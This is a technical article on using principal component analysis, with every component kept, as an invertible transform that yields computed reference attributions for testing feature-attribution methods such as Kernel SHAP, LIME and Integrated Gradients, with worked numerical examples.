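# Principal component analysis as a test of explanation methods: reference attributions from an invertible transform

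## Feature attributions and principal components

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among that input's features. If a model puts a patient's risk of diabetes at 0.8 and the average patient's at 0.3, an attribution splits the difference of 0.5 among blood glucose, body mass index, age and the model's other features. Auditors and engineers use attributions to see what a model relies on. Several methods produce them, but the methods often disagree, and for most models nobody has a correct attribution to compare the results with. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of re-expressing data in new coordinates, partly solves this problem because the change of coordinates has an exact inverse.

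### Why trained models come without correct attributions

No later event can show whether an attribution was correct, as a diagnosis can for a forecast of diabetes. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four attribution methods on a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

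When the correct attributions are unknown, researchers have tried indirect tests. One is to scramble the pixels that a method ranks highest and see whether the model's output falls. But a photograph with scrambled pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Another is to have people draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution lands inside it. This measure is misleading when the model uses the surroundings, as an image network may use the leaf on which a butterfly sits. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise both objections in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They add that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model, or from the side effects of altering the data.

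In the butterfly case, the phrase "ground truth" is ambiguous. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that it can refer to the features responsible for the label in the data or to the features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. An attribution describes the model, so if the network uses the leaf, a correct attribution has to give credit to the leaf, even if a biologist would not.

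### The Shapley value

The most widely studied rule for dividing credit comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Given the profit that every possible group of employees would make, the rule credits each employee with the average amount by which their presence raises it. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit.

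To apply the rule one needs a value function v(S), which states what the model outputs when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set ∅. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S. The first is a weight: if the features arrive in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

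Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), and let an absent feature have the value 0. Then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 1, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 3. With two features every weight is ½, so

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(3 − 0) = 2

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(3 − 1) = 1

Feature 1's attribution is its own term plus half of the product term, and feature 2's attribution is the other half. The two attributions sum to 3, the output at the input minus the output at the starting point (0, 0).

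The attributions depend on the chosen starting point, though. If we start from (1, 0) instead, so that an absent feature 1 has the value 1, the same arithmetic gives attributions of 0 and 2. Neither answer is a mistake, because they compare the input with different starting points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and this is the deeper reason why trained models have no set of correct attributions to check against. Even complete knowledge of the function f does not determine the split. But once the method and all its settings are fixed, a computer can calculate the split, and it makes sense to ask whether another procedure gives the same result.

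### What the model outputs when a feature is absent

Most models cannot run with missing input values, so the value function must include a rule for filling them in. The simplest option is a single fixed value, like the 0 above. Two other options are more common in practice, and both average over many possible replacement values.

The interventional value function fills the blanks with values from other data points, whatever the known features happen to be:

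v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) ]

Here xₛ stands for the known features at their actual values and X₋ₛ for the remaining features, drawn from the data. (Chen and colleagues call this kind "marginal".) In a computation, a finite background sample supplies the replacement values, and v(S) is the model's mean output over that sample. The conditional value function averages only over what the known features imply:

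v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

If the known feature is a person's height, the interventional value function fills in weights from the whole population, and the conditional one fills in weights from people of that height. When the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so both functions average over the same distribution and agree. They generally differ when the features are dependent.

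*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example that shows how much interventional and conditional attributions can differ. The two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores feature 2. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the attributions must sum to ½. In the interventional version, fixing feature 2 at 1 leaves the average output at ½, and the attributions are ½ and 0. In the conditional version, knowing that feature 2 equals 1 implies that feature 1 does too, so v({2}) rises to 1 and each feature receives ¼, even though the model doesn't use feature 2.

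Janzing and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer interventional attributions. Sarpong and Commey report an objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland that this kind runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data. Chen and colleagues consider both kinds useful, since interventional attributions describe the form of the function and conditional ones describe which information it depends on. They also note that conditional attributions are hard to compute because they require an average over data points that match the known values, and exact matches are rare. Very few people, for example, are exactly 5.879 feet tall. Approximations usually require fitting another model or assuming a particular distribution, while interventional attributions need only substitutions from the background sample.

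### Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

The Shapley formula requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which is 256 sets for eight features and over a million for twenty. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of a model's expected output, along with Kernel SHAP, which obtains them by regression. Kernel SHAP switches features on and off, records v(S) for each pattern, and fits a weighted linear model that predicts v(S) from the on/off indicators. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With eight features, a set of one counts twenty times as much as a set of four. The coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly if the regression covers every set, and are estimates if it covers only a sample. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but then assumed independent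 features to simplify the computation, so Kernel SHAP as ordinarily run uses the interventional value function.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and they need not add up to the original model's output. The features in the explanation can differ from the model's inputs. For example, they can be patches of an image instead of pixels. In that case, each altered copy must be converted back to the model's input format before the model can process it.

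Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, applies to models with gradients. It follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the worked example above, with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 1, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods do not always agree. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to feature 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply this example, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

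### Principal components and the way back

PCA replaces the original features with new ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe these as uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance: the first captures as much of the spread in the data as one direction can, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. An eigenvector calculation finds them. Subtract the mean μ from every data point, compute the covariance matrix of the centred data, and take its eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others. Place them side by side as the columns of a matrix W, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The component scores of an input x are then

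z = Wᵀ(x − μ)

Each score is a weighted sum of all the centred features. In *Application of kernel principal component analysis for optical vector atomic magnetometry*, for example, the data are optical spectra, and each eigenvector is a representative spectrum. Each component is a shape across many wavelengths, which may mean more to a physicist than the reading at any single wavelength.

With d features and all d components kept, W is a square matrix whose columns are orthonormal, so WᵀW and WWᵀ both equal the identity matrix. The original input therefore comes back exactly:

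μ + Wz = μ + WWᵀ(x − μ) = x

This holds for every possible x, including those not used to fit the PCA. Conversely, every vector z of d scores corresponds to exactly one x, even if z belongs to no data point.

Suppose that the mean is (0, 0) and the two eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input (3, 1) has the scores 2√2 and √2, and μ + Wz returns (3, 1). Compressing the data with PCA would drop the second component, which has the smaller variance. The reconstruction is then (2, 2), and the residual, the part of the input that is lost, is (1, −1). A model that computes x₁ − x₂ depends only on the dropped component, so it outputs 2 for the real input and 0 for the reconstruction.

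Software can drop components by default. According to its documentation, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, keeps as many components as there are data points or features, whichever is fewer, unless the user sets a number. With 50 data points and 200 features, it returns at most 50 components, which is too few to recover an arbitrary new input.

PCA makes component scores uncorrelated over the data used to fit it, but not necessarily independent. If the data come from a multivariate normal distribution, the scores along the distribution's own principal axes are also independent, so the interventional and conditional value functions agree. For other data, the two functions may differ.

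"Complete" has two unrelated meanings here. A complete transform keeps all the information in the input, as PCA does when it keeps every component. Sundararajan and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that attributions add up to the output minus its baseline value. Other authors call this property efficiency or, like Lundberg and Lee, local accuracy. Calling it the "summation property" avoids confusion. A complete transform doesn't guarantee the summation property, nor does the summation property require a complete transform. LIME coefficients for all d components can fail to add up to this difference even though the transform loses no information, and Shapley values for two components out of eight can add up exactly even when the model receives only an approximate reconstruction of its input.

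### The idea of the test

Kernel SHAP can compute attributions for an input's component scores even when the model accepts only raw features, provided that PCA has kept every component. The inverse transform then turns any vector of scores into an input the model accepts, including the mixtures that Kernel SHAP assembles from the input and the background sample. Running Kernel SHAP on the model preceded by the inverse transform gives the computed reference. The method under test gets the same model and input and the forward transform from x to z, but not the inverse, and is judged by how closely its attributions for the same components match the reference. This restriction is realistic because the features in which people would like explanations often have no inverse. For example, a program can detect from the pixels of a photograph that a face is smiling, but "smiling" does not determine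 the pixels. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, used this arrangement to test a method they had designed for such cases. They call the reference the ground truth, but it is the ground truth only relative to the attribution method, value function and background sample used to compute it.

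## Computing the reference explanation with the inverse transform

### The composed model

The computed reference comes from running Kernel SHAP on the model f preceded by the inverse transform:

g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z))

T turns an input x into its scores z, and T⁻¹ turns the scores back into x. The composed model g applies T⁻¹ and then f, so for PCA with every component kept, g(z) = f(μ + Wz). If z holds the scores of x, then μ + Wz recovers x, and g(z) equals f(x) apart from rounding error.

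The composed model applies one matrix multiplication and then f, unchanged. An analyst could instead train a second model on the component scores and explain that one, but if it behaved differently from f, its attributions would describe the wrong model.

With g in hand, the reference for one input takes six steps:

1. Fit the PCA, keep all d components, and check that T⁻¹(T(x)) returns x for inputs outside the data used for the fit.
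2. Choose a background sample. Compute the scores of each background point and of the input to explain.
3. For a set S of components, make one splice per background point: take the scores in S from the explained input and all other scores from the background point.
4. Map each splice back to the model's own input domain with T⁻¹.
5. Run f on the results and average its outputs. The average is v(S).
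6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every S, and put the values into the Shapley formula or into Kernel SHAP's regression.

Step 4 has to undo any preprocessing done before the PCA. If the analyst first divided each feature by its standard deviation, T⁻¹ must multiply by it again, because f takes inputs in the original units. Eight components and 100 background points require 256 × 100 = 25,600 runs of f, and the inverse adds only a matrix multiplication to each.

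In Python, g is scikit-learn's `inverse_transform` followed by the model's prediction function. The Kernel SHAP explainer in the shap library takes g and the background scores. When all components are kept, an input has as many scores as raw features, so code that mistakenly passes raw values instead of scores runs without an error and returns meaningless attributions. Checking that the attributions sum to f(x) minus the mean output over the background will usually catch this mistake.

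Steps 3 to 5 fit into a single formula, which comes from work on explaining image classifiers by de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*. In the notation used here, their value function is

v(S) = E[ f( T⁻¹( zₛ, Z₋ₛ ) ) ]

where zₛ stands for the explained input's scores on the components in S, and Z₋ₛ for another data point's scores on the rest. The absent scores come from the background whatever the known scores are, so this is the interventional value function, applied to components instead of raw features. When S contains every component, v(S) is f(x). When S is empty, v(S) is the average output over the background. The component attributions therefore have the same total as the raw attributions computed with the same background sample, and the two explanations differ only in how they divide it.

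De Mijolla and colleagues also allow an approximate inverse. The attributions then sum instead to the output for the reconstruction of x minus the average output for reconstructed background points. If the reconstruction is poor, this total may poorly reflect how f behaves on real inputs.

### How the construction became a yardstick

The first users of the composed model mostly wanted readable explanations and were not trying to build a test. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, had a neural network that estimated the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. Cosmologists describe such maps by spatial frequency, so attributions for single pixels were of little use to them. Their method, TRIM, hands the composed model to any existing attribution method, written attr:

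TRIM(s) = attr(f ∘ T⁻¹; s), with s = M ⊙ T(x)

The symbol ∘ composes two functions, with the right-hand one applied first, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask M selects what to score. For one band of frequencies, for example, M has ones inside the band and zeros outside. LIME and Integrated Gradients can both serve as attr. Singh and colleagues mainly used contextual decomposition, a method for neural networks that separates the contributions of features from those of their interactions.

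The TRIM paper notes that, with a perfectly invertible transform, TRIM measures only how well the underlying method attributes importance in the transformed space. It then tests several methods on simulated data with a planted frequency. An exact inverse likewise adds no error of its own to the computed reference.

Singh and colleagues note that if the transform loses information, the explanation may also require the residual, x − T⁻¹(T(x)). One way to include it is to add it back as a constant, so that the composed model reproduces f(x) at the explained input, but a constant receives no attribution. In the earlier example, where f(x) = x₁ − x₂ and PCA keeps only the first component of the input (3, 1), adding back the residual (1, −1) makes the composed model output 2 whatever the component's score is. The component therefore gets an attribution of 0, and the explanation omits the residual,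 which produced the output.

De Mijolla and colleagues faced the same problem with images. They obtained readable features from the Fourier transform, from a learned encoder and decoder, and from a network that edits attributes of a picture such as hair colour. Only the Fourier transform has an exact inverse. In an experiment on handwritten digits, their learned features did not fully separate the thickness of a stroke from the size of the hole it encloses, and they warn that such mixing can corrupt the explanation slightly. When a learned representation gives a strange result, the cause can therefore be the model, the attribution method or the representation. Complete PCA rules out the representation as a cause, although its components may be harder to name than "stroke thickness".

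*Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) defines the composed model for any transform that pairs each input with exactly one transformed point, with PCA as the main case. Brenning's model classified land from satellite images using 46 features, many of them strongly correlated, and 46 separate plots were hard to summarise. A new model trained on the components had an accuracy of 0.791, against 0.801 for the original, and Brenning had seen such retraining do more harm in other work.

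Brenning applied the composed model to partial dependence plots and similar tools, not to Shapley values, but the two are closely related. A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature varies while the others take values from the data. For component k, the height of the plot at an input's own score is v({k}) in de Mijolla and colleagues' value function.

Brenning observes that T⁻¹ stays within the region covered by the data as long as it acts on scores from that region. Splices can fall outside it because they combine scores from different points. A splice looks like an ordinary data point if the scores are independent, but if they are only uncorrelated, it can map back to an input far from any training example, or to an impossible one, such as a household with 1.7 children. Because T⁻¹ returns an x for every z, and f usually produces a number for that x, a splice can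 yield a prediction that means little.

Brenning's R package wiml implements the composed model. It stores the transform in an object called a warper and uses it to "warp" a fitted model. The warped model accepts component scores, converts them back to the original features, and passes these to the original model. It has the same prediction interface as other fitted R models, so any explanation tool that does not need to refit the model can use it. The package has warpers for PCA on all features, on a subset, and on several groups of features separately. *Interpreting Machine-Learning Models in Transformed Feature Space* (Brenning, 2023), the journal version of the work, describes the approach as most useful where groups of features are linearly dependent and PCA summarises them meaningfully.

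In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) add an inverse PCA layer to a trained neural network. This linear layer, with weights W and bias μ, comes before the network's original first layer and leaves the outputs unchanged. They used it to measure the average size of the interactions among a network's inputs. Their measure assumes independent inputs, a condition they concede component scores do not strictly meet. Gradients pass through the added layer, so methods such as Integrated Gradients can run on the extended network directly.

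In 2022, Bitton and colleagues ran SHAP through an inverse transform, a method they credit to de Mijolla and colleagues, and used the result as the reference that Latent SHAP should reproduce. PCA suited this test partly because a lossless transform lets the experimenter add known amounts of error.

### Which direction requires the inverse

Explaining a model f of raw features in terms of principal components requires the inverse transform T⁻¹. To treat a component as absent, we replace its score, then use T⁻¹ to convert the altered scores back into the raw features that f needs as input.

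Explaining a model of components by raw features requires only T. If a model h takes component scores, then h(T(x)) is a function of raw features, and Kernel SHAP can run on it directly. It replaces the absent raw features with background values, computes the scores of the altered input, and runs h. This works when T drops components, and even when T has no inverse of any kind. For example, *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) uses Kernel PCA, a nonlinear relative of PCA, to give each position in a map of the galaxy NGC 1068 a set of component scores. Kernel SHAP then divides each score among the molecular emission lines in the data, without having to turn any score back into emission lines.

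The literature sometimes confuses the two cases. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, write that when a network is trained on component scores, SHAP values for the components must be projected back to the raw features with the PCA matrix, and that the result is only approximate because this matrix may not be invertible. Running Kernel SHAP on h(T(x)) avoids both problems. If PCA has dropped some components, h(T(x)) does not depend on the lost directions, and the attributions correctly reflect that.

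Nguyen and colleagues also object that altering the raw features changes the PCA itself. This happens only if someone refits the PCA for every altered input, and an analyst explaining a finished model keeps μ and W fixed. They propose making PCA the first layer of the network so that SHAP applies to the raw inputs. They point out that if this layer stays frozen during training, the network performs the same as one trained on the components. Composing h with T produces that same network from an existing model without further training.

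### Why rotating the raw attributions fails

One way to avoid the inverse is to compute attributions for the raw features, which f allows, and multiply them by Wᵀ as if they were data. The Latent SHAP experiment used these rotated attributions as its "naive" baseline, and they scored very poorly. A two-feature example shows what goes wrong.

Let the components be (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, let the model be f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and let the input x satisfy x − μ = (1, −3). Suppose the background sample has mean μ. Because f is linear, averaging over the background then gives the same result as setting the absent features to their means. Each raw feature's attribution is its coefficient times its deviation from the mean, so the raw attributions are (2, −3), which sum to −1.

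The input's scores are z₁ = (1 − 3)/√2 = −√2 and z₂ = (1 + 3)/√2 = 2√2. To find the reference, switch on one component at a time:

- With component 1 alone, the scores are (−√2, 0). They map back to x − μ = (−1, −1), where the output is 3 below its average.
- With component 2 alone, the scores are (0, 2√2). They map back to x − μ = (2, −2), where the output is 2 above its average.

The components do not interact in a linear model, so the reference is (−3, 2). It also sums to −1. Rotating the raw attributions gives something else:

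Wᵀ(2, −3) = ( (2 − 3)/√2, (2 + 3)/√2 ) ≈ (−0.71, 3.54)

This ranks component 2 far above component 1, although component 1 changes the output more. The two numbers sum to 2.83, but the output is 1 below its average.

The rotated version also depends on which sign the software happens to choose for each eigenvector. If (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector, so is (−1, 1)/√2, and PCA favours neither. Choosing the opposite sign for component 2 changes its score to −2√2 and reverses the composed model's slope along that component, so the attribution is still 2. But the rotated attribution changes from 3.54 to −3.54. We can measure this effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.

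| Attributions | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | Cosine with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, either sign | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Rotated | −0.71 | 3.54 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Rotated, component 2 reversed | −0.71 | −3.54 | −4.24 | −0.38 |

With the same model, input and shortcut, the cosine changes from 0.71 to −0.38 when the eigenvector routine returns the opposite sign, so a value of 0.71 may not indicate moderate agreement.

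The algebra explains both faults. Write wᵢ for the model's coefficients and δᵢ for the distances of the raw features from their means. The attributions of component k are

rotated: Σᵢ Wᵢₖ wᵢ δᵢ

reference: ( Σᵢ Wᵢₖ wᵢ ) × ( Σᵢ Wᵢₖ δᵢ )

An attribution is a slope times a distance, and a change of coordinates transforms both. The reference therefore contains W twice, so reversing the sign of an eigenvector does not change it. The rotated version contains W only once, so it depends on the sign. Rotation also preserves a vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) but not the sum of its entries, which the summation property concerns.

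Some changes of coordinates leave attributions unchanged. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that a feature's Shapley value does not depend on how that feature is encoded, if the encoding is reversible and treats each feature separately. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the matching property for Integrated Gradients, with the example that attributions are the same for a model that takes Fahrenheit and the equivalent model that takes Celsius. Reversing the sign of a component is a re-encoding of this kind, so it cannot change the reference attributions. PCA itself is not a re-encoding of this kind, because every score mixes all the raw features.

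### No formula converts raw Shapley values

The following example shows that no formula, including rotation, can turn raw Shapley values into component Shapley values without running the composed model. The two components are the same as before, μ = 0, absent features have the value 0, and f(x) = x₁x₂. The inputs (3, 1) and (√3, √3) both give an output of 3. The output is 0 when either feature is absent, so the two features share the 3 equally, and both inputs have the raw Shapley values (1.5, 1.5).

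For the input (3, 1), component 1 alone maps back to (2, 2), where the output is 4, and component 2 alone maps back to (1, −1), where the output is −1. Both components together give an output of 3, which equals 4 − 1, so there is no interaction to share and the component values are (4, −1). The input (√3, √3) lies entirely along component 1, so component 1 alone gives an output of 3, component 2 alone gives 0, and the component values are (3, 0).

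No formula can do the conversion from the raw values alone, because they are (1.5, 1.5) in both cases but the result must be (4, −1) in one and (3, 0) in the other.

The formula would still fail if it also took the input as an argument, which would distinguish (3, 1) from (√3, √3). At the input (1, 3), the models min(x₁, x₂) and x₁/2 + x₂/6 both have raw Shapley values of (½, ½). Component 1 alone maps back to (2, 2) and component 2 alone to (−1, 1). The minimum is 2 and −1 at these points, while the linear model gives 4/3 and −1/3. Neither model has an interaction between the components here, so these numbers are the component Shapley values. The correct answers differ even though the input, baseline, transform and raw values are the same.

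Raw Shapley values generally don't contain enough information about f to determine the component Shapley values. With two features and a single baseline, raw Shapley values summarise the model's outputs at the four corners of a rectangle whose sides run along the raw axes. Component Shapley values depend on the outputs at the corners of a different rectangle, whose sides run along the components. The two rectangles share the input and the baseline as corners, but their other corners generally differ, and the raw calculation does not include the model's outputs there. Obtaining those outputs requires constructing the points with the inverse transform and running f on them.

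### Integrated Gradients under a change of coordinates

Integrated Gradients keeps more of the information needed for conversion, because its attribution for a raw feature is the feature's difference from the baseline times āᵢ, the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight path from the baseline to the input.

Under PCA, a straight path in the raw features is also a straight path in the scores, and the chain rule applies at every point along it. The averaged gradients therefore convert by Wᵀ, and the attribution of component k is

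φₖ = (zₖ − z′ₖ) × (Wᵀā)ₖ

The conversion to component scores works on the averaged gradients, but not on their products with the input. In the linear example above, the averaged gradients are (2, 1). Multiplying them by Wᵀ gives (3/√2, 1/√2), and multiplying that element by element by the scores (−√2, 2√2) gives the reference, (−3, 2). For other linear transforms with inverse x = c + Az, where A is a matrix and c a constant, Aᵀ replaces Wᵀ.

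Someone who has only the raw attributions can try to recover the averaged gradients by dividing each attribution by that feature's distance from the baseline. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use this kind of division to explain audio and heart-signal classifiers by frequency. They place two layers in front of a trained network, one applying T and the other T⁻¹, and pass the attributions one layer further back than usual. Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output backwards layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Their formula for the Fourier transform divides the relevance of each time point by the signal's value at that point, then carries the result into the frequency domain. They show that this step preserves the total relevance.

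Division fails when a feature is at its baseline, because its attribution and distance are both 0 and the gradient cannot be recovered from them. Vielhaben and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, which preserves the total attribution but can distort how it is split. For the earlier function f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with x − μ = (1, 0) and the baseline at μ, Integrated Gradients on the composed model gives (1.5, 0.5). Division with 0/0 = 0 replaces the true gradients (2, 1) with (2, 0), so the converted attributions are (1, 1). Both pairs sum to 2, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. Saving the averaged gradients before the multiplication avoids it.

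The Fourier transform raises a further difficulty, because its coordinates are complex numbers. Each frequency has a coefficient z = p + jq, where j is the imaginary unit, and p and q together encode the strength of the oscillation and its timing. Ordinary Integrated Gradients is defined only for real inputs. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend it with a method called Cross-domain Integrated Gradients. They treat p and q as two real coordinates, apply the usual formula to each, and add the two results:

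φₖ = ∫₀¹ [ ∂g/∂pₖ × (pₖ − p′ₖ) + ∂g/∂qₖ × (qₖ − q′ₖ) ] dα

Using the complex derivative, which is defined as ∂/∂z = ½(∂/∂p − j ∂/∂q), they write the same quantity more compactly:

φₖ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ ∂g/∂zₖ × (zₖ − z′ₖ) ] dα

Re takes the real part, and the factor 2 cancels the ½ in the derivative. For g(z) = |z|² at z = 3 + 4j with baseline 0, the real part contributes 9 and the imaginary part 16, so the attribution is 25, which is the whole output. The attributions are always real and always sum to f(x) − f(x′). If the transform is real-valued, as PCA is, the formula reduces to ordinary Integrated Gradients on the composed model.

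Kechris and colleagues also work out a case in which the formula can be compared with the network's mechanism. The network has one convolutional filter, followed by a step that sets negative values to zero and a step that averages over time. If the input is a pure oscillation of amplitude a, and the filter multiplies oscillations of that frequency by b, the output is ab/π. With a baseline of zero, every other frequency has the coefficient 0 in both the input and the baseline, so the input's own frequency receives the full ab/π. Repeating this for many frequencies shows how strongly the filter responds to each one. Attributions for single time points would repeat along the wave, and the filter's behaviour would be much harder to read from them.

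For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues show that their method agrees with the division formula of Vielhaben and colleagues when that formula starts from Integrated Gradients. The agreement depends on the transform being linear, as both transforms discussed so far are. Under a nonlinear transform, a straight path between two sets of scores maps back to a curved path in the raw features, so gradients averaged along the straight raw path are the wrong ones to convert. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients instead follows the path in the transformed space and applies T⁻¹ at every step, which takes more computation. It requires a differentiable model and a transform that is differentiable in both directions, so it cannot provide a useful reference for a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, but Kernel SHAP on the composed model still can.

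## Choosing the data, the components and the model

The composed model needs an exact inverse, and many transforms besides PCA have one. For any invertible matrix A and any point c, the scores z = A⁻¹(x − c) map back to x = c + Az, and Kernel SHAP on f(c + Az) gives a reference as exact as the one for principal components. Bitton and colleagues chose PCA because it is invertible and loses nothing when all components are kept, but a random rotation has both properties too. PCA differs in that its scores are uncorrelated and ordered by variance.

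### What uncorrelated scores are good for

In real data, two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have values that lie close together, and their difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 0.2. A splice of raw features takes x₁ from one data point and x₂ from another, which raises the variance of the difference to 2. Many splices are therefore unlike anything in the data.

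The principal components here are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals √2 z₂, and every splice of components takes its z₂ from a single real point, so the variance of the difference stays at 0.2. The raw features are a 45-degree rotation of the components, so both representations have exact inverses, but only the components give realistic splices.

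Because these data are normal, interventional and conditional attributions also agree for the components. The model f(x) = x₁ at the input (2, 1) illustrates the gain:

| Features explained | Value function | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Interventional | 2 | 0 |
| Raw | Conditional | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Components | Either | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter has to choose and defend a value function for the raw features, but not for the components, because there the value functions agree. With a finite sample the agreement is only approximate, since the fitted axes differ slightly from the distribution's principal axes. Someone who generates the data can avoid this error by taking the axes from the known covariance matrix.

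### Uncorrelated but dependent scores

Suppose instead that the data are points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the horizontal and vertical axes are valid principal components. Yet each score determines the other up to its sign. For example, if z₁ is 1, z₂ must be 0.

Combining the first score of the point (1, 0) with the second score of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies well outside the circle. Combining the other two scores gives (0, 0), the centre. No data point is near either result.

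The model is now f(x) = x₁² + x₂², which outputs 1 at every point of the circle, and the input to explain is (1, 0). The scores of a random background point are Z₁ and Z₂, and the square of each averages ½ over the circle.

| Known scores | Spliced inputs | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Background points | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ only | (1, Z₂) | 1.5 | 1 |
| z₂ only | (Z₁, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
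| Both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The interventional attributions are ½ and −½, and the conditional ones are 0 and 0. A second model that outputs 1 everywhere matches f at every data point, but its interventional attributions are 0 and 0. The reference correctly reflects a difference between the two functions, but that difference lies where there are no data. A tested method that relies on realistic inputs could not detect it and would score lower.

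The splice (1, 1) is not the score vector of any point on the circle, so Brenning's assurance that T⁻¹ stays within the data region does not apply to it. Brenning also argues that PCA makes partial dependence plots more widely applicable because it removes correlation. This helps with the normal data above, but the raw features on the circle were already uncorrelated, and no rotation makes them independent.

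Shuffling each component's scores separately across the background sample would make them independent, but it would also change the quantity being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show this with the model x₁x₂ and two binary features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is ½. After separate shuffling, both features equal 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average output falls to ¼ and the attributions for the input (1, 1) must add up to ¾ instead of ½.

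A linear model would not have revealed the problem with the circle data. If z₁ is 0.6, then z₂ is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, so its average is 0, the same as when z₁ is unknown. A linear model's average output depends on the absent score only through its average, so both value functions agree. Sarpong and Commey write that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent. That condition is needed for agreement on every model, but the two can agree on a particular model under weaker conditions. Testing whether dependence between scores matters therefore requires a nonlinear model, or data in which the average of one score varies with another.

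### Re-encoding one score and mixing several

Rescaling a single score, like reversing a component's sign, does not change the reference. Suppose we double every value of component 3, in the explained input and in the background, and let T⁻¹ halve it again. Each splice then maps back to the same raw input as before, so every v(S) stays the same, and so do the Shapley values. The conditional value function is also unchanged, because knowing 2z₃ is the same as knowing z₃. The same argument works for any reversible re-encoding of a single score.

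*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) proves the same invariance for Shapley values that divide the variance of a model's output over a whole population. Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to have it only for shifts and rescalings, because a nonlinear re-encoding would bend the straight path along which the method integrates.

Dividing each component score by its standard deviation, an option in most PCA software, therefore does not change the Kernel SHAP reference. It can still change the result of a tested method that measures distances between score vectors. Standardising the raw features before the PCA, however, changes the components themselves. If two features have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the first component is about (0.29, 0.96). After standardisation it is (0.71, 0.71), and the reference explains a different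 set of features.

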